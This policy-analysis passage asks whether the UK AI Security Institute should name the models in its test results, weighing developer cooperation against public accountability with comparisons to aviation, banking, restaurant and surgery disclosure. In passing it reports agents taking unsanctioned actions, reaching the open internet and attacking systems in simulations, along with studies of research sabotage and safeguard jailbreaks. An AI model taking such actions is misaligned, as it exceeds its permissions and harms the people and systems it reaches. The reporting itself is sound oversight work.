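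The developer's consent explains more. In the hacking competition, AISI and Gray Swan kept seven models anonymous at their developers' request, including every model from Google DeepMind and Amazon. This is the only case where the reason for hiding particular names is public. Consent could also explain the lack of named reports on Google's models. Most of the models named come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose collaborations with AISI are the best documented.

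AISI negotiates with developers over disclosure. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read versions without the sensitive information. This agreement covered transcripts, not names, so it does not show that Anthropic could have kept Mythos 5 out of the report. Secrecy would have been difficult anyway, because AISI had to contact GitHub and the people the agent had approached.

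The same explanation can also account for why AISI named the Chinese models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so AISI did not need special access that a developer could have offered on condition of anonymity. It is harder to explain why AISI used colours instead of model names in May 2024, because it attacked those models' safeguards through the standard public interface. The missing names in the Trends Report's persuasion charts are even harder to explain, because AISI's own researchers had already published them.

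The best guess for 2026 is that AISI names a model once the public knows it exists, unless the developer objects. This would explain DERWENT and possibly Google. It would explain the unnamed model in the cheating study only if a developer objected, and there is no sign of that. It also doesn't explain why AISI did not name the five models that did nothing wrong in the July test, unless it saw no need to.

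The guess is hard to check because a refusal leaves no public record. If AISI has published nothing about a company's model, the company may have objected, AISI may not have tested the model, or it may have found nothing worth reporting. Future reports could help separate these explanations. If AISI keeps DERWENT's identity secret after the model is on sale, secrecy before launch was not the only reason for withholding the name.

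Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, may offer a second way to tell whether the gap in the table comes from timing or consent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models. If it tests one of Google's and publishes the score under the model's name, timing will look like the more likely explanation.

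## Whether withholding names keeps developers cooperating

The best defence of withholding names is that it keeps the tests going. AISI cannot force a company to hand over an unreleased model, and a company that expects the tests to produce an embarrassing report naming it may refuse. Neither the government nor the public would then learn anything from AISI about the model before release, which may be worse than getting a warning that doesn't name the model.

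### The developer's choice

AISI's experts may find a flaw before attackers do, and taking part earns goodwill with a government that might otherwise legislate. It also costs staff time and carries some risk of delay or leaks. Call the benefit minus these costs B. Let p be the chance that taking part leads AISI to publish a damaging finding, and D the cost to the developer if the public connects that finding with its model. A developer that weighs only these things will agree to named testing if:

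B > p × D

Masking doesn't reduce the cost to zero, because readers sometimes work out which model AISI tested. If r is the chance that they do, the developer will agree to masked testing if:

B > p × r × D

So masking changes the decision only when B lies between the two expected costs:

p × r × D < B < p × D

Testing is worth £3 million to Alder, one of the invented developers from earlier, but there is a 20% chance of a damaging finding that would cost it £25 million. The expected cost of named testing is therefore £5 million, so Alder refuses. If AISI masks the result and readers have a 10% chance of identifying the model, the expected cost falls to £0.5 million and Alder agrees. The other rows of the table each change one number.

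| Case | Benefit (B) | Expected cost if named | Expected cost if masked | Alder's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | £3m | £5m | £0.5m | Agrees only if masked |
| Alder values testing more | £8m | £5m | £0.5m | Agrees either way |
| Alder barely values testing | £0.3m | £5m | £0.5m | Refuses either way |
| Readers have a 70% chance of identifying the model | £3m | £5m | £3.5m | Refuses either way |
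| Alder can fix the flaw first, which cuts D to £10m | £3m | £2m | £0.2m | Agrees either way |

Masking makes a difference only in the original case. In the last row, advance warning has the same effect as masking, and the public still learns the model's name.

The example also assumes that Alder avoids the damage by refusing, but AISI or someone else could test the model after launch. If the same weakness would have an even chance of coming out anyway, taking part adds only 10 percentage points to the risk. Named testing then has an expected cost of £2.5 million, so Alder agrees to it. Refusing protects a company best when testers would need its help to find the weakness.

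Masking also deprives developers of the good publicity that named testing can produce, even from a high score for a dangerous ability. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, noted Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too powerful for general release, and AISI's results supported that claim. A developer that expects to do well may prefer named testing, so masking is mainly a concession to developers that expect to do badly.

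### What testing is worth and what a bad finding costs

Nobody outside the companies can put real numbers into the inequality, but there is some evidence about each side.

Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had worked with its systems at several stages of development, and that it had changed its defences because of their findings (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. They also point to growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, which would make AISI easier to replace. But Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, CAISI.

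A bad finding about safeguards can cost a developer a lot of money. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos in the summer of 2026, after the US Department of Commerce raised concerns that people could get past its guardrails. The administration later restored access. A company that had been through this would have good reason to fear another report of weak safeguards.

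However, masking the name would not have helped in that case because the officials knew which model they were worried about. Leaving a name out of a public report protects a company from customers, investors and the press, but not from the governments that see AISI's findings and can do the company the most harm.

Being named by AISI may do a developer little extra damage when the developer has already published similar findings. Ticong reports that Anthropic's own assessment found severely harmful actions in about 80% of Mythos 5's simulation runs and 30% of Mythos 5.1's. Those figures come from a different test, but Anthropic published them about its own models, so it is evidently willing to accept some bad publicity.

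### What developers and officials have said

In May 2024, when it published its colour-coded results, AISI reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing. But the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. AISI had not yet named a model in any of its main reports, so withholding names was not enough to secure access.

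The obstacles may have been practical. That spring, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The institute was also only months old, and developers could not be sure how it would treat their results.

The committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused access, which would make refusal more expensive. If being named as a refuser would cost Alder £3 million, agreeing would be worth £6 million to it instead of £3 million, and it would accept named testing.

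Ministers have said more about the benefits of cooperation than about its conditions. In February 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that AISI worked "very closely" with large developers, assessed their models before release and helped them to reduce risks. He did not say that this cooperation depended on anonymity.

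eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that on 8 July Narayan said AISI was getting pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. A month earlier, he had declined to tell Parliament which companies' models AISI could test, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Either those sensitivities had passed by July or they had never been strong enough to rule out naming the companies.

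In the hacking competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at their developers' request. This is the clearest evidence that developers care whether their models are named, but nothing shows that these developers would have stayed out of the competition if the organisers had refused. The developers of the other 15 models, including Meta, whose model did worst, accepted being named.

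The rest of the cooperation argument is largely assumption. The detailed terms on which developers give AISI their models do not appear to be public, so readers cannot tell whether AISI has promised anyone anonymity. No developer appears to have said publicly that it would withdraw if AISI named its models, nor does AISI or a minister appear to have said so on a developer's behalf. Developers might well make such threats in private, but that is a guess.

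### What happened after AISI named models

If naming drives developers away, access should have become worse in 2026, when AISI named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in one report after another.

| AISI's named findings | What happened next |
|---|---|
| April: cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint, which AISI reported on in May |
| April: cyber abilities of GPT-5.5, and tests of whether Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research | In July the minister said AISI was getting early access to recent models from both companies |
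| August: unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 |
| September: unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off and published the results in December |
| October: follow-up on the August incident, naming eight models from both companies | AISI's December report on monitoring included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 |

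The April reports are a weak test of whether naming models makes developers less cooperative, because strong cyber scores may have flattered the companies as much as they embarrassed them. The August and September reports are a better test, because AISI attributed dangerous behaviour to particular products in them. OpenAI kept cooperating after both. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra probably also needed OpenAI's help, since an ordinary customer cannot switch off a model's cyber safeguards.

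Other companies could see how AISI was treating Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026, after the first of these reports, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to pre-deployment testing by AISI and CAISI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The prospect of named reports evidently did not deter them, unless they had secured anonymity. But agreeing to testing does not guarantee access, and Narayan did not include Microsoft or xAI in his list two months later.

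### The model that Anthropic held back

Mythos 5.1 is the one case that fits the fear that developers will stop cooperating if AISI names their models. In August, AISI attributed almost all the unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within weeks, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests, giving no public reason, while OpenAI had allowed testing as usual.

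The rival explanation is pressure from Washington. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the US administration was already deciding in July which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so this control began before AISI published its findings about Mythos 5. Stan reported that an official told Politico the White House's September request to keep new models from AISI followed "our policy with every new frontier model".

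Anthropic's announcement fits this explanation. The company said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't have the model either, though it had just begun testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If Anthropic had withheld the model to punish AISI for its August report, it would have had no obvious reason to withhold it from ENISA too.

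But Washington's policy does not explain everything. Ticong points out that Mythos 5 was also restricted to selected US organisations, yet AISI tested it. OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra in the same period, though American officials may have finished reviewing it first. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations after its models reached real systems in several incidents. That pause could have affected Mythos 5.1 whether or not AISI had named Mythos 5.

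AISI's July incident may have contributed to the White House's request, which came as officials were weighing cyber risks after a series of incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If AISI's was one of them, officials would most likely have worried that agents in a British government test had reached the open internet, and calling Mythos 5 "Model A" in a report would not have removed that worry.

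The releases that followed also favour the American explanation. On 22 September, while the request was in force, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The request applied to both companies, although AISI had far worse findings to report about one than the other.

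The Next Web had suggested that AISI's access to Anthropic's next frontier model before release would show whether this was an exception or a new policy. AISI seems not to have had early access to Opus 5.5, which came out while the American request was in effect. It did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and by then it had published even more about Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic may have been annoyed by the August report, but if so, it was still willing to give AISI early access within months.

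### Why the test is only partial

The main difficulty is that AISI may have named only companies that were willing to be named. If it asks for consent, the developers in its 2026 reports all agreed, and their continued cooperation is weak evidence of what an unwilling developer would do. Google DeepMind may be unwilling, which would explain why AISI has published no report mainly about its models.

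AISI's practice of telling developers about problems before it publishes also affects whether they cooperate. A company that has had time to fix a flaw and prepare a statement has less to fear from the report. If advance notice is what kept Anthropic and OpenAI cooperating, then AISI can name models without risking developers' cooperation only when it gives them that notice.

The government may also have had more leverage over developers in 2026 than when AISI first withheld names. Narayan said in July that the government could eventually legislate as part of its approach, and a wave of incidents with AI agents had made independent testing harder to refuse. A developer might have accepted bad publicity to avoid a law. That pressure eased in December, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory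 frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds warned that if Britain acted alone, it might lose access to technology developed overseas, much as AISI might lose access to models by naming them.

The US government has even more leverage. In July, a Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access. Oxford researchers had made a similar point to MPs the day before, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). If the White House decides who gets a model, AISI's policy on names will make little difference.

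Refusals can also go unnoticed. The public knows about the Mythos 5.1 case because the Financial Times reported it. If a developer quietly gives AISI a model a week later than it used to, or doesn't offer one at all, AISI's publications may look the same as before.

A developer can also cooperate less without refusing outright. It can withhold a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or limit the time for testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argues that the voluntary system affects the design of tests as well as access to models. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. Naming a model might lead its developer to allow only a shallower test next time, and a count of the models AISI has tested would not show this.

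### What pilots report in confidence

The best-known example of anonymity encouraging people to share safety information comes from aviation. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

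The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. In the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove the identifying details. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except when they involve accidents or crimes. It also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. NASA has received over two million reports.

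NASA's reporting system shows that people will share damaging information if they trust the promise of anonymity. But NASA depends on pilots to describe events that nobody else may have noticed, while AISI finds problems itself once it has a model. NASA also keeps the reporter's identity from the regulator, the FAA, which offers relief from penalties. AISI tells officials what it finds and has no penalties to waive. One pilot among hundreds of thousands is also much easier to hide than one leading AI developer among fewer than ten.

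NASA's public database removes the names of pilots and airlines but usually keeps the make and model of the aircraft, so readers can tell which type of aircraft had a faulty warning light. The closest equivalent in AI would be a report that named the AI model but protected the employee who disclosed the problem. Although the aviation system is a good argument for protecting people who report problems, it is a poor argument for hiding which product has them.

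### What banks could not refuse

The American bank stress tests of 2009, by contrast, named the banks. During the financial crisis, investors distrusted all the large banks because they did not know which ones could survive heavier losses. The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest would lose in a worse recession, and published the results for each bank on 7 May. Ten banks needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, of which Bank of America needed about $34 billion.

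The banks had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury would supply it if investors did not. Most raised it privately. Naming the weak banks did not destroy them, partly because each bad result came with a specific remedy and a deadline. It also showed which banks did not need more capital, which an average for all 19 could not have done.

Naming still has costs. The economists Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra wrote in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014) that disclosure could make the financial system more stable but could also backfire. Banks might make worse decisions to look good in the tests. Investors might overreact to the published figures, or do less research, leaving regulators with less to learn from market prices. Banks that insure one another against bad luck might stop once everyone knows which of them is weak.

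Most of these problems have some counterpart in AI. A developer might train a model to do well on AISI's tests without making it safer, which is one reason AISI keeps its methods confidential. Customers might give too much weight to a three-point difference between two models. Outside researchers might stop testing a model that AISI had already covered. The insurance problem has no obvious counterpart, and neither does a bank run, in which fear of a collapse can cause one.

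But the comparison fails on the most important point, because the 19 banks had to take part. Regulators could publish a bad result without worrying that the bank would stay away next time. Goldstein and Sapra asked what disclosure does once the regulator has the information, whereas AISI also has to get it. The stress tests therefore can't show that naming is safe in a voluntary system. They do suggest that most of the cooperation argument for masking would disappear if Parliament gave AISI the power to demand access, since developers could still comply grudgingly but couldn't refuse.

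### Findings for which masking may matter

Overall, the evidence that withholding names helps AISI get access is weak. The competition with Gray Swan shows that some developers prefer anonymity, but no public case shows a developer granting access because AISI promised to withhold a name, or ending access because AISI had published one. Mythos 5.1 is the closest to a case of ending access for that reason, but pressure from Washington explains it better.

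The argument for withholding names is most plausible for serious weaknesses in an unreleased model's safeguards, especially if AISI could find them only with special access. The developer can keep AISI from finding them by refusing the test, and the commercial damage from publication could be large. AISI's named reports in 2026 mostly concerned cyber abilities and models' behaviour, so they provide little evidence of how a developer would react to a headline about its defences against biological misuse. There are also security reasons for caution with those results. Withholding names could well affect cooperation in these cases, particularly from a company that has already asked for anonymity.

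AISI named Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in reports on bad behaviour by AI agents. The reports were probably unwelcome to both companies, but AISI later tested newer models from each. This suggests that naming models in such reports doesn't necessarily end cooperation, though the evidence covers only two companies over a few months, and both may have consented to being named.

The argument is weakest for models that anyone can use or download. A developer cannot prevent AISI from running ordinary tests on an open-weight model, and would struggle to prevent them on a public chatbot. AISI might still leave out the names of these models to protect its wider relationship with the developer, since a developer annoyed by a report on its current model could withhold its next model from AISI.

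## What accountability is lost, and what partial naming could restore

Even if masking persuades some developers to let AISI test their models, other people have to make decisions without knowing which model a result describes. How much this harms them depends on the decision.

### Who needs a name

Public bodies that buy AI need model names more than most readers do. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told them to carry out extensive due diligence on AI systems and their suppliers, according to Computer Weekly's *Public sector buyers of AI tech must interrogate its suitability*. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025, so a council or a hospital can reasonably assume that a determined attacker can probably get past the safeguards of any chatbot on offer. But due diligence is about a particular supplier, and with unnamed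 results the buyer can't tell whether that supplier's safeguards lasted half an hour or five hours.

A named result would mainly help the buyer decide what to ask the supplier, such as whether the developer has fixed a weakness and whether the product keeps the safeguards that AISI tested. It wouldn't settle the choice by itself, because a hospital's booking assistant, for example, could be safer or less safe than the model inside it. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in May 2024 that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features.

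Aggregate results are useful to researchers who study the pace of AI progress, but anyone who wants to check a score needs the model's name, the exact version and the test settings. The Ada Lovelace Institute described the danger of a "bait-and-switch", in which the model that testers receive has little bearing on the one in products that billions of people use. Outsiders could look for this by testing the public version and comparing their results with AISI's score, but only if AISI named the model.

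Whether members of Parliament need the names depends on what they are doing. The UK government said the Trends Report would inform policy decisions, and aggregate results are often enough for that. An MP deciding whether to vote for compulsory safeguards needs to know how many companies have weak ones and how weak they are, which AISI could publish without names. But a select committee can't summon a company identified only as "Provider 1", and a journalist can't ask it for comment. MPs also oversee AISI, and they can't judge whether its private warnings led to a fix without knowing which product to look at.

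Developers with strong safeguards also lose out when results are anonymous. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) describes this problem for restaurants. If diners can't tell which kitchens are clean, a clean restaurant can't profit from its cleanliness and has less reason to pay for it. Similarly, an AI developer that has spent heavily on safeguards gets less for its money if its customers see only "Provider 2". It still benefits from having fewer incidents, and public rankings of named models now give it some credit, but many buyers would give a government's test result more weight than the developer's own advertising.

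### What the critics object to

The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of AISI covers much more than the unnamed models. After speaking to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations, its researchers concluded that such tests can explore what a model does but cannot establish that products are safe. They wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had asked for. When AISI did get access, it could usually only send prompts to the model, without seeing the training data.

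They compared this to testing a new drug against standards set solely by its manufacturer, with a regulator that can't refuse approval. They wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators powers to demand access to models and training data, and to block or withdraw unsafe products. They expected an effective system to cost more than £100 million a year, perhaps funded by a levy on the industry.

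In a later report, described in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the Ada Lovelace Institute again found evaluations insufficient on their own. In May 2026 it warned that many approaches to governing AI still relied on companies' self-assessment and voluntary disclosures, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

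None of these criticisms is aimed at unnamed results in particular. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its criticism in May 2024, three days before AISI released the results that gave models colour names, and did not discuss anonymity. Computer Weekly reported AISI's refusal to name the models in the same article as that criticism, but quoted nobody who objected to the refusal. Cybench, a paper by Stanford researchers, criticised AISI's cyber tests for being closed, which is a different problem from leaving models unnamed.

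A regulator that could keep a dangerous model off the market would have less need to embarrass the developer. AISI has no such power, so publicity is one of the few kinds of pressure it can apply, and it gives up most of that pressure when it leaves out the model's name.

### Does a partial test justify leaving out names?

AISI generally replies that it doesn't make the claims its critics say its tests can't support. In May 2024 it said it was "acutely aware" that models might behave differently in the real world, where people use them in ways that testers have not anticipated. It also said that its work "does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'". Ilott and Leung likewise denied that the tests were safety certificates.

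Because its tests are incomplete, AISI has good reason not to advertise a pass. If its experts spend seven hours attacking a model and fail, someone else may succeed in the eighth hour. But if the experts do break the model, the version they tested has a weakness, whatever else the test left out. The limits AISI acknowledges in its methods therefore give it more reason to withhold the names of models that did well than of models that did badly.

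Readers could still misunderstand a named failure. Leslie made a related point about his restaurant research in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). A standard grade works for restaurant hygiene because diners mostly want the same thing, but it would work less well for health insurers, since some customers want the cheapest and others want the best care. AI models are more like insurers. A law firm that wants contracts summarised has little use for a score on biological misuse, and an overall grade from AISI would mislead it. AISI can avoid this by publishing separate results and explaining what each one measures, as it has done in its named reports on cyber abilities.

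### The unravelling argument

Developers can publish their own results, so it might seem unnecessary for AISI to name anyone. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why companies might reveal even bad results when no law requires it, an effect economists call unravelling.

Suppose five developers score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a test of safeguards. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the five scores but not which developer got which, so they assume that any developer that hasn't disclosed its score has the average score of those that haven't.

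| Step | Scores of silent developers | What customers assume | Who gains by speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | The developers with 90 and 70 |
| 2 | 50, 30, 10 | 30 | The developer with 50 |
| 3 | 30, 10 | 20 | The developer with 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Each time the better developers disclose their scores, the average for the rest falls, and another developer then does better by disclosing than by staying silent. In the end only the worst developer is silent, and everyone can work out its score.

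Markets often don't work like this, so AISI can't rely on developers to disclose the results themselves. The National Restaurant Association strongly opposed compulsory hygiene cards in Los Angeles, though by this logic only the worst restaurants had anything to lose. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats why sellers don't disclose voluntarily as one of the main theoretical problems in the field.

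One answer fits AISI's situation closely. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye pointed out that a silent seller may simply have nothing to disclose. Add five developers that AISI has never tested to the example, and suppose customers expect them to average 50. Customers can't tell these five from a tested developer that is hiding its score. If the developers with 30 and 10 stay silent, the average customers assume for a silent developer is:

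(5 × 50 + 30 + 10) / 7 ≈ 41

A developer that scored 50 still gains by publishing its score, but one that scored 30 would only make itself look worse. Unravelling stops there, and outsiders treat the developer that scored 10 as if it had scored 41. The British government helps create this situation by declining to say which models AISI has tested.

Developers can also choose what to quote. The developer of the system that held out for five hours on biological requests, but ten minutes on others, could truthfully advertise the five hours. The company would appear open about its test results, and customers might not realise there was another result to ask for. They also couldn't verify the claim unless AISI confirmed it.

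The argument also assumes that customers are suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player could reveal or withhold information and the other had to respond. The informed players tended to reveal good news and hide bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A company that buys a chatbot once a year gets very little such feedback.

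Suspicion of unnamed models can also be unfair. In AISI's hacking competition with Gray Swan, Meta's named model did worse than any of the seven anonymous models, though readers might have assumed the anonymous ones did worst.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence for naming comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results in the window, on a card with a letter grade. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

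Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average inspection score rose from around 75% to 90%, though they attributed an increase of only about 5% to the hygiene grade cards. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A had about 5% more revenue than those with a B. They also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

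The admissions figure mattered because higher scores might only have meant that inspectors had become more lenient. Jin and Leslie used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens really were cleaner. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up. They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, during one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, and were already falling when the cards arrived. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same "effect".

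Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They found a large fall in admissions compared with central and northern California, but no significant fall compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Their critics responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, arguing that adding just two earlier years of data removed the evidence for any effect on admissions. They also argued that any effect on neighbouring counties would undermine the original comparison.

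The critics have the stronger argument, because the fall in illness began years before the policy. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still reasonable evidence that customers respond to named grades. But without the fall in illness as evidence, it is harder to rule out that scores rose because inspectors became more generous. AISI could face similar pressure to grade generously, because it depends on the goodwill of the companies whose scores it would publish.

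The dispute also shows what researchers can do with names. Ho and colleagues could find the salmonella outbreak because the original study named the county and said when the cards were introduced. If Jin and Leslie had written about "County A", the 20% figure might never have been seriously challenged.

### Report cards for heart surgery

Naming can also do harm. In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and it later added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see things about a patient that are not in the data.

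Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the year before treatment. After the report cards came in, the average illness of bypass patients in the two states fell by 4–5% by this measure, relative to other states. It did not fall among heart attack patients in general, so surgeons seemed to be choosing healthier people to operate on. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of surgeons said the cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

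The additional operations went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients did worse. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Yet while patients' care got worse, the official death rate among people who had the surgery fell by about one percentage point, the kind of fall that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of better care.

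One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues also note that they measured only the first few years, and that the long-run effects could be positive.

An AI developer might hold back from testing the model it was most worried about. It could also train a model on the test questions, as the Ada Lovelace Institute warns, or block only the kinds of harmful request it expects AISI to try. AISI found that safeguards were already patchy even within a single category of misuse, with some models answering certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, so a good score on the usual requests could hide gaps.

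Masking weakens this temptation by reducing the reward, but doesn't remove it, because developers receive their own results privately and may want to impress the government. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) summarises research suggesting that report cards lead hospitals to improve quality, and to avoid difficult patients, only when the cards are public. Private feedback seems to work better in AI, since Anthropic says it changed its defences in response to government testers' findings. But if the hospital research is a guide, public pressure to improve safeguards would also give developers more reason to game AISI's tests.

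AISI can limit the damage by changing its test questions often, as well as keeping its methods confidential. It could also follow the approach of Dranove and colleagues, who found the harm by looking at everyone who had a heart attack, including those whom surgeons had turned away. AISI would similarly track all the leading models, including those that developers never submitted.

The wider evidence on naming is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which report cards had a minimal effect in leading patients to choose better nursing homes, and another in which school grades affected house prices temporarily. Naming the models in test results probably won't transform AI safety.

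### Between naming and silence

AISI doesn't have to choose between publishing every name and publishing none. It could combine several of the following options.

| Option | What the public gets | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the model after a fix or a fixed delay | The full result, but late | Embarrassment over an old weakness |
| Name the developer and its score band | A way to tell strong safeguards from weak ones | Little in the top band, a lot in the bottom one |
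| List the models tested, without scores | Knowledge of who took part | Some suspicion, and a refusal becomes easier to notice |
| Give the key to an independent auditor | Assurance that AISI's claims are accurate | Almost nothing, unless the key leaks |
| State a reason for each missing name | Knowledge of whom the secrecy protects | Awkwardness if it asked for anonymity |

**Delayed naming** suits weaknesses that attackers could use, but a long delay makes the name less useful to buyers. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 about two months after AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, buyers would often have replaced a model by the time AISI named it after a six-month delay. Researchers and MPs could still use the name, for example to see whether one company's models keep having the same problem. If AISI waited for a fix before naming a model, it would still need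 a deadline in case the fix never came.

**Score bands** would give buyers most of what they need. AISI could sort developers by how long an expert takes to break their safeguards, with bands for under an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. The provider whose safeguards took 30 minutes to break would be in the bottom band, and the one whose safeguards took five hours would be in the top. Bands would also stop people from reading too much into small gaps, like the one between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on cyber tasks.

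However, bands would give a developer just below a boundary a strong reason to improve, or to game the test, and one in the middle of a band much less reason. AISI would also have to date the bands, because its attackers get better and five hours in 2025 may not mean the same as five hours in 2026. A developer with weak safeguards would find being in the bottom band nearly as embarrassing as publication of its exact score, so bands would do little to keep a reluctant company cooperating.

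A list of tested models would fix the problem that Dye identified, because customers could tell a developer that stayed silent about its results from one that was never tested. In the example, customers could no longer mistake the developers with 30 and 10 for the five that AISI had never tested. The list would also narrow down the possible reasons why there are no reports on Google's models.

The list would work best if developers could also publish their own results in a standard form that AISI had confirmed. Restaurants in parts of Los Angeles County had a similar choice for a time, because some cities were slow to require them to display their official hygiene cards. Hygiene improved almost as much there as where display was compulsory. Jin and Leslie caution that those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory. AI developers have less reason to expect compulsion now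 that ministers have rejected compulsory testing.

A list would make re-identification easier, especially if it was short. An annual list of 30 or more models would give away much less than a list of the five in a particular chart. AISI could leave unreleased models off until they launch.

**An independent auditor** would hold a list of which model each label refers to. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, could do this, for example, using security-cleared staff. It could check whether Model A and Model B came from the same developer, and so whether the government was right to claim a 40-fold improvement. It could also check whether companies had fixed the weaknesses AISI reported to them.

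DSIT suggested in 2023 that the institute could be a "trusted intermediary" for companies that can't easily share information with one another. Companies would probably accept an auditor more readily than publication, since their secrets would stay within a small group. But buyers would learn nothing about any product, and MPs would have to trust the auditor instead of AISI.

**Stating a reason** would be the easiest change, because it takes only a few words beside each label, such as "unreleased", "weakness not yet fixed" or "at the developer's request". AISI and Gray Swan cited developers' requests for the seven hidden models in their competition. Readers could then tell whether withholding a name protects the public or a company. AISI would also have to decide whether it had a reason to withhold each name.

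Developers might dislike seeing "at the developer's request" beside a poor result, and some would probably agree to be named instead. Others might refuse to be tested. AISI could reduce that risk by agreeing with developers on the possible reasons for withholding a name before testing starts, when neither side knows the results.
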